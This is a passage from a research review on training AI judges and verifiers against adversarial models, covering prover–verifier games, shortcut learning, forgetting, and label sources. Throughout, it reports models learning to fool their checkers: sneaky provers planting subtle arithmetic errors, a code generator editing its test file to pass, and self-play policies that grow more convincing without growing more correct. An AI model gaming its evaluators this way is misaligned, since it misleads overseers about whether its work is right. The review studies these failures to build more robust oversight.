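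Attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. When it had a thousandth, the signed relative and Goodharting attackers kept finding exploits until round 4. These results do not show that attacks became impossible. Kirchner and colleagues did not try common attacks from outside the training scheme, such as those that use the verifier's gradients.

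They also used a best-of-*n* test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that a more accurate prover couldn't raise the score just by supplying more correct answers. With up to 2,560 solutions per problem, the verifier's choice was correct more often in later rounds. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so clearer solutions may account for part of this gain.

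The scheme worked over a limited range of verifier sizes. Training followed the same pattern for verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute, but at 1/10,000 it became unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions. A verifier that can't follow even a clear solution gives the prover little incentive to write one. When asked for the age of someone's father, for example, the prover wrote a long string of phrases about introducing useful notation and answered 385 dollars instead of 45 years.

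When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A capable verifier may also accept solutions that people would struggle to follow, which would weaken the pressure for clarity. They acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both extremes. A developer would still have to find a suitable size gap for each new task.

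As the verifier improved, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one early solution, it got several calculations wrong and contradicted itself. In round 3, it worked on a problem about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, where one gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It set out every step properly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the paint needed from three gallons to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

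GPT-4 checked small portions of such solutions. The average score rose from round to round while the worst portion's score stayed very low, so the errors had become more concentrated. These solutions could help train critics, which need examples of realistic mistakes.

### Tests with people

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions from the base prover, the helpful prover after each round, and a prover trained only for correct answers. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They had to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. Each contractor worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

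The contractors became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds of training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the base prover, even though it solved many more problems. The training therefore preserved the legibility of the base model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, while improving its answers.

When trained for correctness alone, the prover began to solve each problem several times in different ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still correct. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when evaluating these solutions as when evaluating less optimised ones.

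The transfer from a small verifier to people is the most interesting result because people played no part in the reward. However, it has been shown only for short problems under severe time pressure, and with more time the contractors might have found many of the errors in the less legible solutions.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell in later rounds, but practice can't, because it should have raised their accuracy. The human results for the equal-sized verifier and for iterative Goodharting come from the same pilot.

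### Rewarding only persuasion

Iterative Goodharting directly tests whether repeatedly retraining a judge delays reward hacking. In each round, the prover trained on the verifier's score until its accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then added correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint of that run to the next verifier's training data.

The prover's reward could be computed without the answer key that the verifier's training required. The alternating training resembles the periodic replacement of reward models, whose effect Gao and colleagues had estimated in theory, except that the prover restarted from its initial weights in each round instead of continuing from its latest ones.

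In later rounds, overoptimisation generally took more steps to appear, although the verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute sometimes got worse. Verifiers with between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most. Up to this size, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. The prover's accuracy also reached a higher peak with larger verifiers.

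The improvement did not always carry over to other attacks, and verifiers trained this way only sometimes became harder for sneaky provers to fool. They did become better at choosing among balanced sets of correct and incorrect solutions. In the pilot, people judged solutions from three successive rounds about equally well. Fatigue could have hidden an improvement, so this is not good evidence that legibility stayed the same, but the approach still has no demonstrated benefit for human judges.

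Comparing the rewards suggests that the sneaky role does more than add training data. A prover rewarded only for its score produces wrong solutions when they happen to be convincing, whereas a sneaky prover is trained to produce convincing wrong solutions from the start. Testing this properly would require repeating the main human test with both rewards.

### Alternating training on code

Hammond and Adam-Day later used a similar schedule on a harder task. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from one or more GPT-4o provers. Half of the programs contained a bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted, usually by changing about seven characters. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained both models from scratch on all the conversations collected so far.

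In some versions, the verifier could question the prover over several turns, whereas Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues had allowed the prover only one message. Every version, including debate, did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two versions with questioning but no competing provers improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. In most versions, there were also fewer programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, a rough measure of its worst-case performance.

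The training method may have exaggerated these gains because it kept only conversations that ended in a correct verdict. A verifier that began by rejecting most programs therefore received few examples of correct acceptance and became even less likely to accept one. This happened to both the verifier trained alone and the one in debate.

When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive versions changed little. Using the labels better therefore provided some of the benefit that had seemed to come from the prover. The change also improved every version's worst-case performance, especially debate's.

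### Separating the solution from the explanation

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training the helpful prover for legibility as well as correctness produced only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. They call this loss a *legibility tax* and suggest that it may arise because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. One model could instead solve the problem by any method, and another could turn the result into a readable proof.

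Kim and Lee (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They put the legibility tax at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy against 80%). They first train a *solver* for correct answers, then keep it fixed while a *translator* rewrites its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the explanation convincing. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

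This requires a weaker form of completeness. The verifier has to accept the prover's solution when it is correct, but the prover no longer has to be correct every time:

$$
c(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi(x)) = 1
$$

Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for this game. At a verifier-first equilibrium, the translator is faithful to the solver, and the verifier is complete and sound. If the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translator must defend it, and the verifier must reject it.

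The training reward treats these cases differently. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier's scores for them are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A version earns −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below average. Any other version earns its rescaled score, with the sign reversed if the solver was wrong. With four versions, the rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so even a very convincing explanation of a wrong answer earns at least about −1.7, which is more than the −2 for an unconvincing one. The reversed sign therefore only partly removes the incentive to defend the solver's mistakes.

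The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, both small models, released in 2023 and 2024. Each side trained on 8,000 grade-school problems over eight rounds. For comparison, Kim and Lee trained an ordinary helpful prover by a method close to that of Kirchner and colleagues. They measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
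| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have changed the accuracy. The table therefore shows that the translator learned to copy the answer. The method removes the tax only if its explanations are as legible as those of an ordinary prover, which Kim and Lee did not test with people.

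The paper's samples are only partly reassuring. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. In round 0, the faithful translator wrote a wordy explanation that included the final addition, 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, its explanation was much shorter but went from 126 to the answer of 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator presented the same two steps and gave 126 as its answer. A reader has to work out the last step to tell which answer is right. The verifier may be able to do this, in which case it can judge both answers correctly without penalising the omission.

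The comparison with ordinary training also leaves the cause of the tax uncertain. Kim and Lee changed several details of the earlier method and stopped their ordinary prover at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's score. The ordinary prover also had to write its explanation without first working through the problem, whereas the translator started from a completed solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. Many newer models reason privately before they answer, as the generator did in Kenton and colleagues' (2026) debate experiments. An ordinary prover that did the same might avoid much of the tax without a separate translator.

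## Judges that learn the adversary's habits instead of the truth

Retraining a judge requires correct labels, but the resulting judge can still be poor because the labels show only which answers are wrong, not why. If the current adversary's wrong answers share a habit of style, the judge can reduce its errors by learning to spot that habit, which is often easier than finding the mistakes. Such a rule, which machine learning researchers call a *shortcut*, stops working when the adversary starts writing differently.

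### A shortcut learned from perfect labels

Suppose half the answers in a judge's training data are correct and plain in tone. The other half are wrong, 90% of them are emphatic, and every answer is labeled correctly. A judge that rejects emphatic answers and accepts the rest errs only on the plain wrong answers, which make up 5% of the data, so it scores 95% without evaluating the arguments. If the adversary then stops using an emphatic tone, the judge accepts every answer and its accuracy falls to 50%.

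A judge that can follow arguments may fall into the same trap. Suppose its reading of an argument is right 85% of the time, for correct and wrong answers alike. Among the plain answers in the training data, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by ten to one. If the judge reads a plain answer and thinks it has found an error, the odds that the answer is correct are still

$$
10 \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 1.8
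$$

or a probability of about 64%. The judge therefore accepts the answer. On the training data this is the best verdict available, because most such alarms are false. But once the adversary turns plain, the judge keeps accepting everything and scores 50%, when it could have scored 85% by trusting its reading.

After the change, the judge's probabilities still reflect some of what it detected, averaging 0.93 for correct answers and 0.69 for wrong ones. A reward based on these probabilities would still favour correct answers, but the gap is about half what it would be if the judge relied on its reading alone.

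### How easily Kirchner and colleagues could tell the provers apart

The prover–verifier experiment on school mathematics created the conditions for this kind of shortcut. After the first round, the verifier's training data included solutions from both helpful and sneaky provers. The helpful prover wrote most of the correct solutions and the sneaky prover most of the incorrect ones, so the role that produced a solution largely predicted whether it was correct. Kirchner and colleagues gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions overall, but this didn't remove the correlation. Balancing the numbers within each role would remove it, but that would be hard to do late in a round, when the sneaky prover writes few correct solutions.

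To measure how different the two roles' solutions looked, they trained a very small discriminator only to identify which role had written a solution. They trained a separate one every 400 steps of prover training, on a small set with equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions. They measured its success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC), which is the probability that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one helpful and one sneaky solution. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

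| Prover's reward | ROC AUC early in training | ROC AUC late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | Near 1 by the end of the first round | Near 0.5 throughout the last round |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | High | High |

Such a small model probably could not check the mathematics, so a score near 1 suggests that the roles differed in superficial ways. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesise that once the roles have separated like this, their solutions no longer help make the verifier more robust. They advise designers of prover–verifier games to check whether the rules encourage early separation.

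The gated reward plausibly leads the verifier to learn the sneaky prover's habits instead of the truth, because the sneaky prover can escape its fixed penalty most quickly by being wrong in any way. In training, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly under this reward, while its persuasiveness rose more slowly than under the signed relative reward. The signed relative reward prioritizes persuasion, which pushes both prover roles towards whatever the verifier currently scores highly.

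This evidence fits the hypothesis, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test it causally. The discriminator's success shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the verifier used it. The two rewards also differ in ways other than the separation they produce, and the researchers had tuned the verifier's data mixture for only one of them. The low scores in the last round may have a simpler cause, since the sneaky prover needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in later rounds and may have spent much of the last one writing solutions similar to the helpful prover's. A direct test would keep the reward fixed, rewrite both roles' solutions in a common style for half of the runs, and compare how well the resulting verifiers resist new attacks.

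### A co-trained discriminator that relied on length

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a co-trained model relying on a superficial feature. The researchers wanted language models to succeed at a task while writing as people do. They rewarded the generator with its score from a task-specific checker multiplied by a discriminator's estimate of how likely the output was to have come from a set of demonstrations. The discriminator trained alongside the generator and learned to tell the generator's outputs from the demonstrations.

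In one task, the generator wrote short stories, the demonstrations were stories written by people, and the checker was a language model that compared the two. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The generator responded by changing the length of its stories, which swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues then gave the discriminator only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. Training became more stable, and the checker gave the generator's stories higher scores.

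Length was a legitimate clue for this discriminator because its task was to recognise who wrote a story, but a judge of correctness would be wrong to rely on it. Still, the swings show what can happen when a judge and a generator respond to each other through a superficial feature. Summaries would be a riskier remedy for a judge of mathematics or code, because a summary that leaves out the adversary's style may also leave out its error.

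Learning the adversary's habits can be useful when the habit is the fault. In another task, the generator had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it could also pass by editing the file that tested its answer. Generators rewarded only for passing the test did this almost every time, so their apparent success rate exceeded their true rate by more than 96 percentage points. With the co-trained discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1% by the end. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign of the generator's work. This was possible because only 10% of the demonstrations included cheating. If most of them had, cheating would have looked like the behaviour to imitate.

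### Forgetting yesterday's adversary

A judge trained only on its latest adversary can also lose its defence against earlier ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. As a neural network learns a new task, the changes to its weights overwrite what it needed for an old one. In the emphatic-answer example, a judge retrained only on plain answers is no longer trained to reject emphatic ones. If it stops rejecting them, the adversary can use them again.

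The clearest evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces fake examples, such as images, while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The labels are correct because the training program records which examples are fake, so wrong labels cannot explain any failure.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put all its points in one place until the discriminator learned to reject them there. The generator then moved to another place, and it kept circling this way indefinitely. The discriminator at step 3,500 classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. In a second experiment, they tracked the discriminator's scores for the same fake images of handwritten digits from step 10,000 to step 200,000, and the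 scores appeared random.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured this forgetting in isolation. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 fakes at regular intervals. They then trained a single new discriminator on each set in order, without showing it the earlier fakes again. Its ability to recognise the previous set dropped steeply each time it learned a new one. In ordinary GAN training the discriminator takes only a few steps before the fakes change, so the experiment may exaggerate how abrupt the forgetting is.

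Thanh-Tung and Tran also used a one-dimensional GAN, which makes the connection between forgetting and shortcuts easy to see. The only real example is the number 0, and the generator produces one fake number, say 2. The discriminator can separate them perfectly with the rule that smaller numbers are more likely to be real. But this rule gives −2 a higher score than 0, so the generator lowers its number past 0, the discriminator reverses its rule, and the two oscillate. Thanh-Tung and Tran proved that a one-directional rule is the best response to the current fake, even for a discriminator that could learn to give 0 the highest score. When they kept one old fake from the other side of 0 in the training data, the discriminator's score peaked at 0 within ten steps.

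They identify two causes of forgetting: training doesn't use earlier fakes, and recognising the current fakes takes different knowledge from recognising the old ones. The second cause disappears if one rule works against every adversary. In their experiments, a penalty that made the discriminator's score change gradually between fake and real examples encouraged such a rule, and the discriminator then consistently gave old fakes low scores. A judge that checks reasoning should benefit in the same way, because each new adversary gives it more practice at the same skill, whereas a judge that relies on shortcuts has to replace one with another.

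The GANs were small networks trained from scratch, mostly on points and images. A large language model starts with extensive knowledge of mathematics and argument, and a few rounds of training on debates may not erase much of it. So the GAN results are better evidence of how forgetting works than of how severe it would be in a language-model judge.

### Keeping earlier adversaries in the training data

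The most direct remedy for forgetting is *replay*, in which the judge trains on answers from earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. Kirchner and colleagues did this by giving every earlier round an equal share of the verifier's data. The table compares three ways of judging in the emphatic-answer example. In the mixed data, half the wrong answers come from the emphatic adversary and half from the plain one.

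| Adversary in the training data | Reject emphatic answers | Trust the reading of each argument | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Equal mix | 72.5% | 85% | 88.4% |
| Plain | 50% | 85% | 85% |

A judge that faces only the emphatic adversary can reach the best verdicts by rejecting emphatic answers, without reading the arguments. Against the mixture of adversaries, the best judge still rejects emphatic answers, but it also has to check the arguments for the rest.

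Replay has drawbacks. Kirchner and colleagues kept the total number of solutions per problem constant, so each new round left less room for the others. The share given to earlier rounds was the main setting they tuned. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier GAN method that filled half of each training batch with old fakes, which halved the number of current ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran say that the number of samples needed to represent an old adversary grows exponentially with the complexity of the data, so a small archive may miss most of what that adversary could do.

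A mixture of adversaries also can't reveal a shortcut that works on all of them. Kirchner and colleagues' provers all started from the same weights, and the sneaky ones received the same instructions, so some habits could easily have persisted from round to round.

Some alternatives avoid storing old answers. Liang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most for recognising earlier fakes:

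$$
L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2
$$

*L*_new is the discriminator's loss on the current fakes, θᵢ is one of its weights and θᵢ* is that weight's value after earlier training. *F*ᵢ estimates how much the earlier performance depended on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the eight clusters, the penalty raised a standard score for the quality and variety of the generator's points from 2.8 to 7.7, compared with about 7.9 for real data. The gains were smaller for image generators that already used other stabilising methods.

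The penalty protects a shortcut as readily as a real skill. Liang and colleagues let the protection fade over time so that it would not lock in the mistakes of the early discriminators, which were poor. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) also describes a method that acts on the generator instead, averaging its weights over time so that the data changes more slowly and the network learning from it has less to forget.

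### Restarting the judge and separating the questions

Kirchner and colleagues restarted the verifier from its initial weights in every round, which removes any shortcut it has stored. A rule that worked only in round 1 then has no advantage over other rules when the verifier trains on the new mixture. Restarting also removes everything useful, so without replay the verifier would learn nothing about earlier adversaries. With both restarts and replay, it learns from all the rounds together instead of one after another, so it cannot forget as the GAN discriminators did. The shortcut will still return if it fits the mixture better than checking does.

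Training the judge and the provers on separate questions keeps the judge from relying on memorised answers. But it doesn't stop the judge from learning to judge answers by their style, because emphatic answers look much the same on any question.

Kirchner and colleagues used replay, restarts and separate questions together and did not test the effect of removing each one. Their verifiers became more robust, but how much each measure contributed is unknown.

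### Removing the tell from the arguments

A developer can also make correct and wrong arguments more alike in style before the judge sees them. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) when building ScamCourt, a debate system that decides whether a YouTube video promotes a scam. A prosecutor argues that it does, a defender argues that it doesn't, and a judge reads both sides along with the video's text and twelve of its frames. The debaters and the judge are all fine-tuned versions of the same small model, with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

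A larger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the original training arguments. For each video, it used genuine quotations and images to build misleading cases for the wrong verdict. The case for the correct verdict began as an explanation written for the dataset. A judge trained on the unedited texts could have learned to favor whichever one read like an explanation rather than advocacy. GPT-5.5 therefore rewrote each explanation as advocacy in the style of the misleading argument, keeping the original claims and evidence.

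The roles in ScamCourt also reveal less about which side is right than those in the prover–verifier game. A sneaky prover's role requires a wrong solution, whereas the prosecution argues "scam" whether or not the video is one, and its instructions don't reveal which side is right. The prosecution's habits therefore appear in both correct and incorrect arguments. Style could still carry some real information, because the debater may recognise a weak case and argue it differently, but a debater trained to win would learn to hide that difference.

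Training a debater creates another possible tell. Once it has learned the correct and misleading arguments for a particular video, it may repeat parts of them when it debates that video again. A judge trained on these debates could learn to recognise the repeated material, which will be missing when the system meets a new video. Wang and colleagues prevent this by *cross-fitting*:

1. They divide the training videos into two halves with similar mixtures of content.
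2. They train one debater on each half.
3. Each debater then argues about the videos in the half it has not seen.
4. The judge trains on these debates, together with the debates GPT-5.5 wrote and some videos without any debate.
5. A final debater, trained on all the videos, argues the new cases.

The judge therefore trains on the kind of arguments it will evaluate in use, made by debaters that have not memorised the case. This requires training the debater three times instead of once.

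Wang and colleagues measured how often a misleading argument changed a verdict that had been correct without it. They compared ScamCourt with its underlying model before any training and after training on the videos without debates.

| Judge | Accuracy on new videos | Verdicts changed by a misleading argument alone | Verdicts changed when both sides argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B), untrained | 82.3% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
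| Qwen3-VL (8B), trained without debates | 92.7% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), ScamCourt | 93.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B), untrained | 83.8% | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B), trained without debates | 92.9% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B), ScamCourt | 94.4% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Ordinary training made the Qwen model more accurate but easier to mislead, so accuracy on the videos was a poor guide to how the judge would handle arguments. Training on debates made the model much harder to mislead, though it judged only about nine more of the 1,324 test videos correctly.

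Some of that resistance may come from learning an adversary's habits. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments for both training and testing, using the same method. ScamCourt's judge had seen thousands of such arguments, while the judge trained without debates had seen none. Testing the judges on misleading arguments written by a different model, or by people, would separate skill at weighing evidence from familiarity with GPT-5.5's way of misleading.

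Wang and colleagues did not test style matching or cross-fitting separately, so the improvement could come mostly from training on debates of any kind. Their debaters also learned by imitation and received no reward for winning, so they had no chance to discover what the judge had come to rely on and adapt their arguments to it.

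## Where the judge's training labels come from

Replay, restarts and style matching help a judge learn more from correct labels, but they don't produce the labels. Those can come from an independent source of truth such as an answer key, from people who read the policy's latest answers, or from the models, through debate wins, majority votes or the judge's own verdicts. The sources that take less effort to collect from leave more of the judge's errors uncorrected.

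### Ground truth on some of the questions

A ground-truth label records whether an answer is correct. These labels mark every wrong answer in the training data as wrong, however persuasive it is, although a judge can still learn shortcuts from them. But, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer with labels for every question would train the policy on them instead. The case for a judge therefore depends on whether what it learns from labelled questions transfers to unlabelled ones.

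The judge also has to do better than the simpler alternative of training the policy on the labelled questions and hoping that it generalises. Policies sometimes do generalise well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as a model given college problems. A judge helps only if the ability to evaluate answers transfers further than the ability to produce them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) builds on this possibility by training reward models on easy problems and using them to score solutions to hard ones, which an automatic check could do only with the correct answers.

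*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. They trained a language model to judge, using verifiable rewards, and then trained a policy on the judge's comparisons between several answers. The policy did better than policies trained with rule-based checks or conventional reward models, both on mathematics and physics questions whose answers are hard to check automatically and on instruction-following tasks that have no correct answer. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned from an answer key to recognise errors in new mathematics problems, which also suggests some transfer.

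In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, the judge worked best when it was trained on answers from the policy it would later reward. It then outperformed judges trained on other models' answers and larger models that had only been given instructions. So a judge has to work on answers from unfamiliar models as well as on unfamiliar questions. Training it on the policy's answers beforehand helps with the first problem, but those answers become outdated as the policy learns.

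A high score on labelled data can also overstate what a judge has learned. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a mathematics solution was correct, using about 560,000 labelled attempts. They then froze it and used its predictions as the only reward to train a policy. Given one correct and one incorrect solution from the trained policy, the model scored the correct one higher 96% of the time, but about 84% of the time when both solutions addressed the same problem. Much of its success came from recognising which problems were hard, which it could do almost as well after reading only the first 256 tokens.

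Despite its very large set of training labels, the frozen model gave longer solutions lower scores even when they were equally correct. A policy rewarded with the raw score exploited this and stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues corrected for length using 512 newly labelled solutions from the policy, and reduced the score to pass or fail so that scoring above the pass mark earned no extra reward. The policy then matched one trained on true labels throughout. Both the labels and the later training concerned mathematics, so the result is little evidence of whether the judge would work in another field.

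The work needed to obtain correct labels varies widely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes Absolute Zero, a system that generates its own programming problems and gets the answers by running code, so its labels need no human work. In machine-learning research, by contrast, checking an idea means running an experiment. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) replaces these experiments during policy training with a frozen critic that predicts whether an idea will improve on the current result. The critic's predictions still gave the policy a useful signal, most clearly on a graph-generation task. For specialised science questions, labels may have to come from experts, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* reports that even people with doctorates can get up to 40% of the problems wrong. If experts tend to make the same mistake,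 a judge trained on their labels will learn it too.

### Fresh human labels

People can label answers to questions that have no key. Online preference training collects their verdicts repeatedly, instead of once as in ordinary RLHF:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each question.
2. People choose the better answer.
3. The developer updates the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
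4. The policy trains against the updated reward model for a while, and the cycle starts again.

Having people label new samples of the policy's outputs in each round keeps the labels close to what the policy is writing now, which a fixed judge can misjudge. But people must keep labeling for as long as training continues, and each round can correct only the exploits that appear in its sample.

Suppose an exploit appears in a share *p* of the policy's answers and people label *n* answers chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this to reach 95%, the sample must satisfy

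$$
n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}
$$

Catching an exploit that appears in 1% of answers takes 299 labels, and catching one that appears in 0.1% takes 2,995. In the emphatic-answer example, the share of emphatic answers grew from 2% to 7% while the policy was still improving, which would have cut the number of labels needed from 149 to 42. As an exploit spreads, a new round of labels is therefore more likely to catch it. A developer can also sample answers from where exploits should be concentrated. If an exploit in 1% of all answers appears only in the highest-scoring tenth, it makes up 10% of that group, so 29 labels from that group are enough.

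Finding an example of an exploit only helps if the person labelling it notices the error. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, evaluators accepted about 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. At that rate, if an exploit appears in 1% of answers, it would take about 1,000 labels to have a 95% chance that somebody marks at least one example of it as wrong. It would take 299 if labellers caught every error.

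Even then, most labels on the exploit would be wrong. A judge trained on them would learn to accept such answers about 70% of the time. More labels would only make it more confident in that figure, because they average out careless mistakes but not mistakes that most people make. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking gives an authoritative tone and attractive formatting as examples of features that reliably win human approval and that optimisation then exaggerates. Reducing these shared mistakes requires better labelling, for instance by giving labellers more time, tools for checking claims, or practice with feedback on their verdicts.

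### Wins, verdicts and agreement

Labels produced by the models themselves require little more than computing time. But if the labels record who won each debate, the judge is trained to predict its own verdicts, because it decided the winners.

A judge trained to imitate its own individual verdicts will keep accepting answers at the same rates. If it accepts some kind of wrong answer 90% of the time, then 90% of its labels for that kind of answer will be "correct", and the best prediction is 90%. Training on the majority of several verdicts does change the judge. The table shows this for the judge from the emphatic-answer example, assuming nine independent verdicts on each answer.

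| Kind of answer | Accepted by a single vote | Accepted by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 80% | 98% |
| Plain, wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Emphatic, wrong | 90% | 99.9% |

A judge trained on the majority verdicts becomes more accurate on plain answers, which it only occasionally misjudged before. But it already misjudged most emphatic answers, and after training it misjudges almost all of them. A policy would therefore still learn to write emphatic answers.

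Using a different model to supply the labels helps only where the two models make different mistakes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for writing tasks without a correctness check. A separate judge rewards the critic when its criticism identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and the revision improves that aspect of the text. The critic can therefore learn to identify only the weaknesses that this judge detects. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other may develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

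### A verifier trained on majority votes

Agreement between separately written solutions is more informative than agreement between verdicts on one solution. If a model attempts a problem many times, its mistakes may scatter over many answers, while its correct solutions all reach the same one. Earlier work on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) therefore used the most common answer as the label, called a *pseudo-label* because nobody has confirmed it.

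The reward can be right even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, but the most common answer, which becomes the pseudo-label, is 15. A solution that gives 9 correctly earns no reward. But training makes the model more consistent, so fewer solutions give scattered answers and more repeat the popular mistake, which is rewarded. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of correct rewards under TTRL fell from about 95% to 80%, while only about 70% of its pseudo-labels were right.

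CoVerRL adds a verifier that looks for popular mistakes. A single model acts as generator and verifier, and no answer key enters its training.

1. The generator solves a problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The verifier checks up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. If it doesn't approve more than half of them, the program drops the problem.
3. For the remaining problems, the verifier earns reward for approving solutions with the most common answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest one, in equal numbers.
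4. The generator earns reward for giving the most common answer. It also practises correcting solutions that the verifier rejected.

During training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed at about 5%. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%. Better filtering probably explains only part of this increase. If 70% of the most common answers are right, rejecting 22% of the wrong ones brings label accuracy to 74%, and rejecting 50% brings it to 82%. The rest of the increase presumably came from the generator's most common answers becoming more accurate.

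Across three small models, CoVerRL raised average first-attempt accuracy by 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points over voting alone. The verifiers also became better at evaluating solutions from other sources. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, a public test for judges, the Llama verifier's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0, so it had learned to do more than recognise its own usual answers.

The method depends on details that keep the verifier from learning shortcuts. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing training scheme that didn't balance the examples, the verifier learned to reject everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. When the verifier couldn't reason at length before its verdict, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to a statement that the answer was right or wrong, and it judged much less accurately.

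The verifier still accepted about half of the wrong answers. If most of the model's solutions share an error and the verifier accepts it, step 3 rewards the verifier for doing so. Repeating the process adds no independent evidence that could correct the verifier.

### Self-play against the model's own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) removed the vote and used the model's own verdict as the reward. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, then judged its answers without an answer key. Training made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length when it wrote the answers, to leave plenty of room for error.

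After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, as before. A more lenient judge does not fully explain the increase. Zhou also used a frozen copy of the original model to judge wrong answers on a smaller set of questions, and it accepted 65% of those from before the first round and 89% of those from after it. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation in acceptance disappeared and accuracy rose slightly.

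The answers also fooled other models. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only when all three approved it. This panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before the self-play and 65% afterwards. Training directly against the panel made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The policy also became better at fooling a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training.

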